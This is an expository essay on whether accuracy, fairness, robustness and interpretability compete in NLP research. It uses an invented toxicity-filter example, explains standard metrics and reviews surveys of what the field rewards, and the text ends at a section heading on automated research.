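# Accuracy, fairness, robustness and interpretability as competing goals in natural language processing research

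## What do accuracy, fairness, robustness and interpretability mean in NLP research?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language, including translating and summarizing texts, answering questions about them, and sorting them into categories. Almost all NLP systems are now machine-learned models rather than sets of hand-written rules. Researchers collect texts, often paired with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit them. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of text and can handle many different tasks on request.

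Researchers judge NLP models first by accuracy, the share of test items a model gets right. A model should also work about as well for one group of people as for another (fairness) and keep working when its input contains typing errors or comes from an unfamiliar source (robustness). People should be able to understand why it gives the outputs it gives (interpretability). Hardly anyone objects to these goals, but it can be difficult to choose between two models when all four matter, and the choice is harder because each of the four words has several meanings.

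### Training, testing and ranking

The basic experiment is simple. Researchers split a collection of labeled texts in two, train a model on one part and count its errors on the other. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what the resulting number can support. For a model f and n test items, the empirical error is the average

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is a text, yᵢ its correct label and ℓ the penalty for a wrong output. Researchers usually care about something else, the expected error, which is the average penalty on new texts from the same source. The empirical error is a good estimate of it only if the test items played no part in building the model, if they are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and if there are enough of them.

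A benchmark turns this experiment into a public contest, with a problem to solve, a standard dataset with a fixed split, a scoring rule, and a leaderboard that ranks models by their scores. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the American defence research agency DARPA adopted benchmarks in the late 1980s. AI researchers had promised machine translation and object recognition within months or years, and the agency could not tell whether anyone had made progress.

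Benchmarks have worked better than their critics expected, at least for ranking models. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, models largely keep the same order from one image dataset to another, although their absolute scores do not carry over. Rankings are less reliable for large language models. Outsiders often cannot find out what text a model was trained on, so a high score may reflect training on similar material. Many leaderboards also combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models to one can change the order at the top.

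### Three toxicity filters

An invented example makes the four goals easier to compare. A website wants to remove toxic posts and has three filters to choose from, X, Y and Z. It tests them on 1,000 posts that people have labeled toxic or harmless, 800 in standard English (group A) and 200 in a minority dialect (group B). It then runs the filters on a set of misspelled posts. X and Y are neural networks with millions of numerical settings, too many for anyone to follow by eye. Z is a list of words, each with a weight, and it flags a post when the weights of the post's words add up to more than a fixed limit.

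| Filter | Group A (800 posts) | Group B (200 posts) | All 1,000 posts | Misspelled posts | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 75% | 91.0% | 74% | No |
| Y | 91% | 89% | 90.6% | 70% | No |
| Z | 88% | 84% | 87.2% | 80% | Yes |

X wins on overall accuracy, with 910 posts right against 906 for Y and 872 for Z. Y has the best score on the group that each filter handles worst. Z copes best with misspellings and is the only one a moderator could check line by line. (That a word list should cope best with misspellings is a stipulation of the example. It is no general truth about word lists.)

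Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter data. All five classifiers tended to label tweets in African American English abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English. Some of this bias came from the labels in the data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarizes a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues in which annotators became significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its likely dialect. The problem persists in moderation with large language models. *When to Invoke* (2026) describes such models as oversensitive to mentions of minority identities and less sensitive to indirect attacks on majority groups.

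### Values, meta-objectives and metrics

The site's owners may hold the value that nobody should lose their voice online because of the dialect they write in. They therefore require any filter, or any other model they use, to serve different groups equally well. Fairness in this sense is a meta-objective, a general quality that people want in models on any task, as distinct from the task itself. X's score of 75% on group B is a metric, a number that stands for that quality.

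Each of these steps involves a choice that people can get wrong. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) take their vocabulary from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things they cannot observe, such as socioeconomic status. They call the thing being measured a construct and the procedure for measuring it an operationalization. One of their examples is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its makers defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. But where the police arrest one group more readily than another, this definition exaggerates how often the first group reoffends relative to the second.

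Fairness is harder still, because people disagree about what it means. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the long dispute over fairness formulas is mostly a dispute about values, and that framing it mathematically excludes the people with the most at stake. This seems right, and it matters for any claim that two goals conflict, because a better metric may resolve a conflict between metrics but not one between values.

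Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the same thinking to generative AI and show how much work it takes to turn a concern into a measurement. Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot demeans social groups. It must first decide which groups to consider and what counts as demeaning. Then it needs signs that someone can count, such as sentences that equate a group with an animal or a disease. It also needs annotators, instructions for them and a rule for adding up their counts. If the definition is written down, a disability campaigner can argue about it without knowing anything about the software.

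### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy also needs some care. If 100 of 1,000 posts in a separate test are toxic, a filter that flags nothing is 90% accurate.

For this reason researchers often report F1, which ignores the harmless posts that a filter correctly leaves alone. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that really are toxic, with recall, the share of toxic posts that the filter flags:

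F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A filter that flags 80 of the 1,000 posts, 60 of them correctly, has a precision of 75% and a recall of 60%. Its F1 is 0.67, and its accuracy is 94%. The filter that flags nothing has a recall of zero, so its F1 is zero by convention.

When a task has several categories, researchers often compute an F1 score for each and report the average as macro F1, which gives rare categories the same weight as common ones. But Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under that name. One averages the categories' F1 scores, while the other averages precision and recall across categories and then computes F1 from those averages. On the filter just described, treating "toxic" and "harmless" as the two categories, they give 0.817 and 0.820. The difference can reach 0.5, though, and can change which system ranks first.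 Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, surveyed recent research competitions and found that organizers often chose their metric without a convincing argument. A claim that fairness reduces "accuracy" therefore depends on which measure of accuracy the researcher means.

All these scores measure agreement with human labels, so if annotators misjudged the posts of group B, a filter can score well on group B by repeating their mistakes.

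### Fairness between groups

The oldest of the common formulas, demographic parity, requires a model to give a certain verdict equally often in each group:

Pr(flagged | group A) = Pr(flagged | group B)

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) repeat two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender could choose carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among those from another, and still satisfy demographic parity by approving the same percentage of each. Second, demographic parity can rule out a perfect model. If 10% of the posts in group A and 5% of those in group B are toxic, a filter that makes no mistakes violates demographic parity because it flags a higher percentage of group A's posts.

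Their own proposal, equalized odds, compares like with like:

Pr(flagged | toxic, group A) = Pr(flagged | toxic, group B)

Pr(flagged | harmless, group A) = Pr(flagged | harmless, group B)

A perfect filter always passes this test. Hardt and colleagues also propose a weaker version, equal opportunity, which applies only to people who deserve the good outcome, such as borrowers who would repay. For a toxicity filter, the good outcome is staying online, so equal opportunity would require harmless posts in both groups to have the same risk of removal.

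NLP researchers more often skip the separate error rates and compare performance group by group. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest figure that results:

min over groups g of Pr(correct | g)

For X it is 75%, for Y 89% and for Z 84%. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, use a related measure, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, and tie it to the intuition that fairness exists for the sake of the worst off. X has a gap of 20 points and Y a gap of 2. The gap alone is a poor guide, since a filter that scored 70% on both groups would have no gap but would serve everybody worse than X does. Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, therefore look at both measures.

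These numbers also aren't enough to determine whether Y satisfies equalized odds. If all 22 of Y's errors in group B are harmless posts that it removes, speakers of the dialect have a grievance that isn't visible in the 89% accuracy figure. Some fairness formulas also can't be satisfied together except in special cases, so a model can be fair by one and unfair by another.

The best-known test of this kind on real data is CivilComments, one of ten datasets in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020). It contains 448,000 comments on online articles, each labeled for mentions of eight identities, including female, Muslim and Black. One harmless comment asks what Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing. A model that has learned to associate those words with abuse will flag it. Researchers split the comments that mention each identity into toxic and harmless ones, which makes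 16 groups, and use the lowest group accuracy as the score, so both kinds of error that matter for equalized odds count. In *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), ordinary training, which minimizes the average error, had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared but the lowest worst-group accuracy, the same pattern as filter X.

However, CivilComments groups posts by the people they mention, while the invented example groups them by the people who write them. Cabello and colleagues use the term empirical fairness only for equal performance across the people who use a system. They distinguish this from association bias, which concerns how a model represents words for groups, such as whether "woman" lies closer to "nurse" than "man" does. Researchers have often assumed that removing association bias makes a model fairer.

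Cabello and colleagues use a toy example to show that removing a model's biased associations need not make it fairer. Four groups live in the north, east, west and south and share a vocabulary of seven words. Each group expresses negative feelings partly by using the word for another group. Southerners, for example, say "northern" when they complain. A model trained on their sentences will link all four group words with negativity. Removing the link for "northern" doesn't help northerners, who never use the word, and it hurts southerners, because the model no longer recognizes some of their complaints. The correction would help northerners only if they used the word for themselves differently from everybody else. In tests on widely used language models, the researchers also found no correlation between measures of association bias and empirical fairness.

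### Robustness to errors and to new sources

Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, bring most definitions of robustness under one formula. Train a model f on texts from a distribution D, then test it on texts x′ with correct labels y′ from a different distribution D′. The model's robust accuracy is

E₍ₓ′,ᵧ′₎∼D′ [f(x′) = y′]

or, in words, the share of items from D′ that it gets right. What varies is where D′ comes from.

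Researchers can make robustness test data themselves by perturbing ordinary texts. They swap letters, replace words with synonyms, paraphrase, or add a distracting sentence at the end of a passage. Most such tests assume that the correct label stays the same, but often it does not. Wang and colleagues cite a study of existing techniques in which a significant portion of the altered texts had a different correct label or made human raters disagree. When the label has changed, the test can mark a correct answer wrong. Other researchers deliberately make small edits that change the correct label, and a robust model must change its output to match. A model that ignored every small change would do well on tests where the label stays the same but badly on these.

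D′ can also arise unintentionally, whenever the texts a model is used on differ from those it was trained on. This is called distribution shift, and Koh and colleagues describe two forms. In domain generalization, the test data come from sources that were absent from the training data, as when a filter trained on news comments is used on a gaming forum. In subpopulation shift, the sources stay the same but their proportions change. Formally, the training data are a mixture Σ q_d P_d, where P_d is the distribution of texts from source d and q_d is its share, and the test data have the same P_d but different q_d.

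In the invented example, filter X has the highest overall accuracy when 20% of posts come from group B, but it loses its lead to Y once that share passes about 22%. If the site's audience changes until half the posts come from group B, X falls to 85%, behind Y at 90% and Z at 86%, although the filters themselves haven't changed. Worst-group accuracy therefore measures robustness as well as fairness, since it is the lowest overall accuracy that any mix of the two groups could produce. Wang and colleagues count dialect among the natural shifts for much the same reason.

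A drop in score can be hard to interpret. X's score falls from 91% to 74% on misspelled posts, but those posts might be harder for other reasons, such as being shorter or full of slang. Koh and colleagues recommend holding the test data fixed where possible and varying the training data. One kind of robustness also doesn't guarantee another. They cite work on images in which a method that improved robustness on a standard dataset consistently reduced it on satellite photographs.

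### Interpretability, faithfulness and plausibility

Interpretability is the vaguest of the four. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that researchers regularly claimed it for their models without defining it, and argued that people ask for it when a test score leaves out something they care about. In one of his examples, a model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This matched the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to treat first would have given them lower priority for the care that had reduced their risk.

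Lipton distinguishes two meanings of interpretability, one of which is transparency, or understanding how the model itself works. The strictest form of transparency is simulatability, which means that a person could work through every calculation from the input in a reasonable time. Decomposability is a weaker requirement that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency means understanding the training procedure, for example by proving that it always reaches the same solution.

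The other is post-hoc explanation, which people produce after the fact for a model they may not understand. A second model can generate a justification in words, or a picture can show what a network has learned. A local explanation covers a single decision, for instance by highlighting the words that would most affect the output if changed. The system can also present similar cases from its training data. None of these methods changes the original model, so its accuracy stays the same.

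Filter Z is decomposable, since each of its weights belongs to a word. Whether it is simulatable depends on the length of the word list. Lipton points out that an unwieldy set of rules or a very deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. With a list of 50,000 words, a reader could look up any single weight but could not take in the whole list at once.

The main question about explanations produced after the fact is whether they are true. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. The paper uses "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. Suppose X removes a post and highlights the word "idiot", but actually based the decision on a spelling typical of the dialect. The explanation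 is plausible but unfaithful, and it hides a fairness problem. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst one when much depends on the explanation, as when a judge reads one beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

Asking people whether an explanation looks good therefore cannot establish faithfulness, and neither can testing whether it helps them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, even though every explanation would be false.

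To test faithfulness, researchers remove the highlighted words and see whether the output changes (comprehensiveness), or keep only those words and see whether it stays the same (sufficiency). To test plausibility, they compare the highlighted words with a rationale, the part of the text that a human annotator marked as the reason for the decision. Brandl and colleagues report sufficiency for faithfulness and, for plausibility, the share of the human rationale that the model's explanation recovers.

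Some models are designed to give faithful explanations. In one design, a first module selects some of the input words as a rationale, and a second module makes its decision from those words alone. Jacovi and Goldberg think a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" still needs testing. Researchers had made the same claim about attention, the component of a neural network that weights the words of its input, until later experiments cast doubt on it. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation of a complex model to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, so they would rather measure how faithful an explanation is.

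### Three ways for goals to compete

People who say these goals compete may mean that they compete for researchers' attention. A team that spends a year improving a model's overall accuracy has no time that year to work on dialect. Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2022), in *Square One Bias in NLP*, find that most papers that go beyond accuracy on English take up only one further concern at a time. This kind of competition comes from limited time and from what the field rewards, so it would exist even if the fairer model were always the more accurate one.

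Goals can also conflict when models are ranked. On a leaderboard that counts overall accuracy, X beats Y by four posts in a thousand because it gets 32 more right in standard English and 28 fewer in the dialect. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (2020) argues more generally that users benefit from a fairer or more robust model even when its leaderboard score does not change. A different scoring rule could rank Y first, and how much weight each quality should get depends on the rule's purpose.

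The strongest claim is that goals compete within one model, so that improving one makes another worse. The table of filters cannot establish this, because although X and Y differ in both respects, their scores don't rule out a fourth filter with 95% on group A and 89% on group B, which would reach 93.8% overall and beat them both. To find out whether such a filter is possible, researchers need either a proof that it is not, or experiments that start from the same model, train it towards one goal and measure what happens to the others. Brandl and colleagues take the experimental approach, training copies of one language model for fairness, explainability or neither, and scoring every copy on both.

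## Which of these goals does NLP research reward, and why does accuracy come first?

Competition for researchers' attention is easier to document than a conflict inside a model, because papers are public and anyone can count what they test. Ruder and colleagues did this for the 461 papers presented as talks at the 2021 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), one of the field's two leading conferences. They recorded the languages and metrics in each paper, and whether it made a practical contribution to any of four concerns: handling several languages, fairness, efficiency (using less computing time, memory or data) and interpretability. They did not count a paper towards a concern if it only stated good intentions in its introduction.

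Of these papers, 69.4% tested only on English and 38.8% used no metric other than accuracy or F1. More papers contributed to efficiency (17.8%) than to multilingual work (13.9%), interpretability (11.7%) or fairness (6.3%), and 56.6% contributed to none of the four. Ruder and colleagues use the name "square one" for the default experiment, in which researchers train a standard model on English and try to raise a performance score.

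The 38.8% figure understates how dominant performance scores were. Translation researchers have their own quality scores, so a paper that evaluated only translation quality would not be counted under "accuracy or F1". The share was 15.5% in the translation and multilingual track, but 91.7% in information extraction, where researchers pull names and facts out of text. The 56.6% figure is a better guide to how many papers stayed at square one.

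Researchers who go beyond accuracy usually address only one other concern. Only 6.1% of papers contributed to more than one of efficiency, fairness, interpretability and multilingual work, and most of those paired efficiency with something else. Fewer than 1% combined two or more of the other three. None of the 18 papers in the interpretability track contributed on fairness, and none of the six in the ethics track contributed on interpretability. Ruder and colleagues also checked ten papers from an interpretability workshop, where a second concern might help a paper stand out, and found only one that had one. This makes it hard to learn whether the goals conflict, because researchers can't observe a trade-off between fairness and interpretability in a paper that measures only one of them.

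Robustness was not among the four concerns, so the count leaves open how often researchers tested it.

Prizes are a better measure of reward than a count of topics, since fairness papers may be rare because few people wanted to work on fairness. Only one in eight of the award-winning papers at the conference addressed more than one concern. ACL also gives a Test-of-Time Award to older papers. Of the eight that received it in 2021 and 2022, seven ran their experiments only on English and six aimed only at accuracy or F1. But those eight papers date from 1995 to 2011, when there was little NLP research on fairness to honor.

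Students meet the default NLP experiment in the first task of their introductory course. Ruder and colleagues asked teachers around the world about this task, and 71 replied. The most common answer, at 31.9%, was sentiment analysis, deciding whether a text is positive or negative. More than three quarters used English data, and more than three quarters told students to optimize accuracy or F1. Yet fewer than a quarter of the teachers were native English speakers, and in about two thirds of the classes most students shared a first language other than English.

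### The values that authors put in their papers

The reasons researchers give for their experiments are evidence of their priorities, as are the experiments themselves. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two prestigious conferences on machine learning in general. The papers were from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line and marked every sentence that presented some property of the work as desirable.

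Performance came up in 96% of the papers. In 89% the authors valued generalization, meaning good results across different data or tasks, and in 88% they stressed building on earlier research. Numerical evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%) followed. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, although the team had started with a list of ethical principles to look for. In 68% of papers the authors mentioned no social need their work might serve, and in 98% they mentioned no possible harm.

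The close reading found that authors almost always defined performance as correctness averaged over test items, with every item counting equally, and did not discuss the choice. This choice puts X ahead of Y in the toxicity filter example, because 800 of the 1,000 posts are in standard English. Authors also used words like "progress" and "improvement" as synonyms for higher accuracy. Although 84% of papers praised efficiency, only 15% valued needing few resources. Most authors liked efficient methods because they could train bigger models with them.

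Reading like this takes a long time and involves judgment. Pairs of annotators agreed only moderately on which values a given paper contained (a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They agreed much more on which values were most common overall.

*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) examines 226,600 abstracts from 32 subfields, published between 2013 and 2022. It tracks ten values, one of which combines fairness, bias, privacy and ethics. Two of the researchers labeled 1,032 sentences by hand. The team then built lists of words that signal each value, which reached F1 scores between 0.71 and 0.88 on held-out sentences. Abstracts in AI subfields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalizability and novelty. Over the decade, seven of the ten values became more frequent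 in abstracts from AI subfields, including NLP. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that researchers had begun to state their values more clearly. That seems a better explanation than a change of priorities, since seven values can't all have gained at one another's expense.

Counting words can miss or misidentify the values in a paper. "A fair comparison" has nothing to do with fairness between groups, and a researcher can report worst-group accuracy without ever writing "fair". Birhane and colleagues tried keyword searches and simple classifiers, and found that these favored values that are easy to spot and missed those that authors expressed indirectly. Jiang and colleagues found that authors mostly do express values indirectly, for example by writing "we propose a technique" to claim novelty. They also warn against extending results from abstracts to whole papers.

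A deeper problem is that authors write for reviewers. For *Research Borderlands*, Bhatt, August and Antoniak (2025) interviewed ten senior researchers who publish in several disciplines and asked them to explain how they had rewritten a paper's introduction for a different community. Nine said that they highlight different aspects of the same work. One said that NLP researchers care about numbers and scale, and doubted that education researchers do. A paper's wording is therefore weak evidence of what its authors care about, but fairly good evidence of what they expect the community to reward. On that point, the two studies of values agree with the count of experiments.

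### What researchers believe, and what they think others believe

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey conducted in May and June 2022. The 327 respondents had each co-authored at least two papers in ACL publications in the preceding three years, and they made up about 5% of everyone who met that condition. They said whether they agreed with a series of blunt statements, then guessed what percentage of their colleagues would agree.

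| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| The field focuses too much on benchmark performance | 88% | 65% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | 58% |
| Most recent research on building explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |
| Ethical considerations can sometimes be at odds with the progress of science | 74% | 59% |
| Better data and more accurate models could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |

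The last row is the most relevant to why accuracy comes first. If better data and higher accuracy would also solve the ethical problems, it would make sense to work on accuracy and let fairness follow. Only a quarter of respondents believed this would happen, but respondents overall thought that nearly half of their colleagues believed it.

Michael and colleagues worry that such misjudgments steer research. A young researcher may avoid a topic she thinks important because she expects reviewers not to value it. This surely happens, but it can't be the main reason researchers keep writing benchmark papers, because respondents guessed that 65% of their colleagues were unhappy with the focus on benchmarks. People who believe that most others share their complaint, and who still write these papers, are probably responding to incentives.

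The answer about explainable models is hard to interpret because "on the wrong track" could mean that researchers are asking the wrong question or that they have found the wrong answers, and some respondents objected to the phrase. 31% of respondents worked on interpretability and analysis themselves, so the answer did not come only from outsiders. The 74% who saw a possible conflict between ethics and science were not ranking the two. Some of those who disagreed explained that ethically regressive work shouldn't count as scientific progress at all, so their disagreement was as much about the meaning of "scientific progress" as about the facts.

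The sample also leaned towards Twitter users and towards Americans, who made up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL's members. Researchers in Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents but 26% of members. Still, the gap on benchmarks was 23 points, so the sample would have to be very unrepresentative to reverse the result.

### The influence of interpretability research

Interpretability research has done very well by some measures, which makes it a useful test of what the field rewards. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) traced citations among 185,384 papers connected with ACL and EMNLP, the other leading conference, and surveyed 138 people in the field. It defined interpretability research broadly, as any work that aims to better understand how NLP systems behave or work inside, so the category includes studies of robustness.

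The number of interpretability papers at the two conferences rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track that existed throughout that period. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from 2023 has a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen translation paper from the same year. Most citations of interpretability papers come from researchers working on other topics.

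But a paper can cite interpretability research without relying on it. Mosbach and colleagues looked at the 50 most cited papers outside the area, which mostly introduced popular datasets, models and methods. The academic search engine Semantic Scholar rated 22 of them as drawing heavily on at least one interpretability paper and 28 as drawing heavily on none. They conclude that the most influential work acknowledges interpretability findings but isn't driven by them. Most survey respondents thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without this research, but not impossible. When asked about particular subfields, 72% called it very important for work on bias, while 31% said it was not important for engineering large language models.

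Interpretability research does help people build new methods, though seldom ones that become widely used. The team examined 456 lesser-known papers from outside the area that drew heavily on one of its ten most cited works, and over a third of them proposed a new method.

Several respondents rejected the study's premise that interpretability should be judged by how much it improves other people's systems. One said it was enough that interpretability is cool. They have a point, because if "impact on NLP" means higher scores, accuracy is bound to rank above interpretability.

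### Research on trustworthy NLP since 2021

The field has changed a great deal since these surveys and counts were made. In *From Interpretability to Control*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) provide newer data on part of it. They classified all 144 papers in the published proceedings of TrustNLP, an annual workshop on trustworthy NLP that began in 2021. One of the researchers labeled each paper from its title and abstract, two language models did the same independently, and the researcher reviewed every case in which the three did not fully agree. A paper could have several labels.

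| Main concern | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Fairness and bias | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Robustness and attacks | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Truthfulness | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 13 |
| Ethics and safety | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Privacy | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The workshop grew from 8 papers in each of its first two years to 28 in 2023 and 41 in 2026, so raw counts can mislead. Gupta and colleagues call fairness the most stable theme, which is true of the number of papers, but its share of the workshop fell by about half, from 5 of 16 papers in 2021 and 2022 to 6 of 41 in 2026. Explainability fell from 9 of the first 16 papers to 2 of 28 in 2023, then rose to 13 of 41 in 2026.

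Interest in explainability collapsed and later returned. In 2021 and 2022 the typical NLP system sorted or ranked texts, and researchers had the model on their own machines, so it made sense to ask which words had led to a decision, and they could find out. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many researchers could reach the most interesting models only through a company's interface. These models wrote whole paragraphs that might be false, so researchers turned to questions about truthfulness instead.

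The papers of 2026 use different methods, known as mechanistic interpretability. A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, before it produces an output. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that researchers train to detect some property from those numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the numbers down into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers hope that people can understand each feature. In activation steering, researchers change the numbers while the model is running to see how its output changes. Researchers are again asking why a model did something, and they can now test an answer by changing those numbers.

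These methods have their own problems. One 2026 paper at the workshop found that probes that seemed to distinguish kinds of reasoning were actually detecting the task's format. In another, edits to a single layer easily destroyed a model's memory of a fact but rarely repaired it.

The meaning of robustness has also changed. Early work perturbed the input, while much of the recent work concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules. Researchers at the workshop began to study several goals together in 2024, when the experiment by Brandl and colleagues on fairness and explainability appeared there.

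A workshop that accepts only papers about trust cannot show how much of NLP research is about trust. Gupta and colleagues compared the workshop's mix of topics with that of 2,169 papers from four larger conferences and found the two broadly alike. But they had selected those papers by looking for words such as "bias" and "robustness" in the titles, which excluded papers about accuracy alone. Lamsiyah (2026), in *Responsible NLP*, still finds it necessary to argue that accuracy and benchmark performance are no longer sufficient, although most NLP researchers held a similar view in 2022.

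### Why accuracy comes first

If 88% of researchers think the field focuses too much on benchmarks, something must be keeping benchmarks in place. The best account of why they persist is *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023), which draws on long interviews with 26 NLP researchers, conducted between November 2022 and May 2023.

Older researchers remembered a small field in which everybody at a conference knew everybody else. DARPA supplied what one of them called "patient money", with no deliverables attached. Researchers would demonstrate a system, and it counted as a result if it did something no machine had done before. The number of people publishing in ACL venues then grew from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022. That many people, most of whom have never met, can't settle whose method works better through reputation and conversation.

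The interviewees dated the rise of shared tests to the late 1990s and early 2000s, after the 1993 release of the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammatical structure marked by hand. Researchers could run their systems on the same sentences and compare scores. DARPA was already using benchmarks by then, but one interviewee remembered that funding came to depend on annual measurements when Anthony Tether became director in 2001. Some interviewees mourned the earlier culture. Others were glad to see it end and thought benchmarks had brought people together and stopped them from clinging to methods that were elegant but didn't work.

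Accuracy fits this system better than the other goals do because it is easier to measure. Once a labeled test set exists, measuring accuracy takes almost no extra work and gives a single number. To measure fairness, researchers have to find out which group each text belongs to and choose among competing formulas. To measure the plausibility of an explanation, they have to collect human rationales.

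Peer review reinforces the advantage. The interviewees told Gururaja and colleagues that a higher benchmark score is the only result that needs no further justification to reviewers. One described the immediate goal of a typical paper as gaining another 2% and getting the bold entry in the table. Ruder and colleagues point out that conferences assign each paper to reviewers from a single area, such as interpretability. An author who writes about interpretability and fairness together does twice the work and risks having reviewers appreciate only half of it. Ruder and colleagues suggest that authors instead tick every concern their paper addresses, so that organizers can find reviewers for each.

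Existing software and models also favor accuracy. Interviewees said that shared tools had cut the time a new student needs to get started from six months to a few weeks, but the tools also give everyone the same starting point. In 2021, 46.7% of the papers in ACL's archive cited BERT, a language model that Google had released three years earlier. A researcher who studies fairness or interpretability will naturally study it in the model that others use, and others use that model because of its scores. Ruder and colleagues give generalized additive models as an example of what gets neglected. These models add up a separate effect for each input, so a person can inspect the effects one at a time. But they had not been shown to match the best black-box systems, and few NLP researchers pursued them.

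The influence of commercial demand is harder to judge. According to Ruder and colleagues, companies favor languages with many users, and can ignore fairness and interpretability as long as customers accept an accurate black box. Whether customers are content with what leaderboards reward is a separate question, and *Utility is in the Eye of the User* frames it in economic terms. Companies have become more involved in research. In the sample of Birhane and colleagues, the share of papers with at least one corporate author rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, 74% said that private firms had too much influence on the field. But industry may not be what keeps researchers chasing benchmarks. In the interviews, people at companies tended to see benchmarks as an academic preoccupation, and one said that most benchmarks are not real tasks.

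Accuracy also comes first in time. Interviewees described a cycle that starts when someone publishes a powerful new method. Researchers apply it to one task after another and collect the easy gains. When those run out, they turn to the method's flaws, and work on interpretability, bias and efficiency becomes more prominent. The TrustNLP counts fit this pattern, since robustness and truthfulness appeared there only after the first successful chatbots. If each new method arrives before researchers finish the critical work on the last one, the other goals will always lag behind accuracy.

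Researchers don't necessarily admire accuracy most, even though the field rewards it. Several interviewees described "pushing numbers" as low-status work, suitable for graduate students who need publications. One mid-career researcher was happy to leave it to them and do something interesting. Researchers who have already built careers on benchmarks have the most freedom to ignore them.

### The case for one standard experiment

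There is a reasonable argument for square one, the usual experiment that measures accuracy on English data. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training technique works should compare a system that uses it with one that doesn't, and keep everything else the same. If she also uses a familiar model and a well-studied English dataset, others can compare her result with hundreds of earlier ones. If she switched to Finnish, a new architecture and a new fairness metric all at once, nobody would know which change explained the result.

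Ruder and colleagues raise this defense themselves but think it is only superficially convincing, because it assumes that a technique which helps in one setting will help in others. That would be true if the effects of these factors simply added together, but there is evidence that they don't. They cite a study of pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting many of its connections. In translation for languages with little training data, pruning made the model worse on rare phenomena but more robust to unfamiliar text. The gain in robustness did not appear for languages with plenty of data, so a researcher who tested only the standard setting would have missed it. Another study found that techniques for speeding up translation had little effect on quality but greatly amplified gender bias.

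The toxicity filters show how easily this kind of damage can go unnoticed. Suppose a trick makes filter X faster, raises its accuracy on standard English from 95% to 95.5%, and lowers its accuracy on the dialect from 75% to 73%. The filter still gets 910 of the 1,000 posts right, so anyone who checks only overall accuracy will report that the trick does no harm.

Ruder and colleagues would ideally test each technique in as many settings as possible. Since that is impractical, they propose that researchers pick settings at random from those that matter, so that the field as a whole covers more of them. This is persuasive as advice to a field of 18,000 people, but less attractive to the individual author, who would give up the comparison with earlier work that reviewers expect, while the benefit would go to everyone. The proposal can also be reconciled with controlling other factors, which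 requires only that the two systems in a comparison differ in a single respect. Researchers can still run the comparison in a language other than English and report more than one score. The experiment with the faster filter was well controlled, and lacked only a second score in its results table.

### Automated research with a single score

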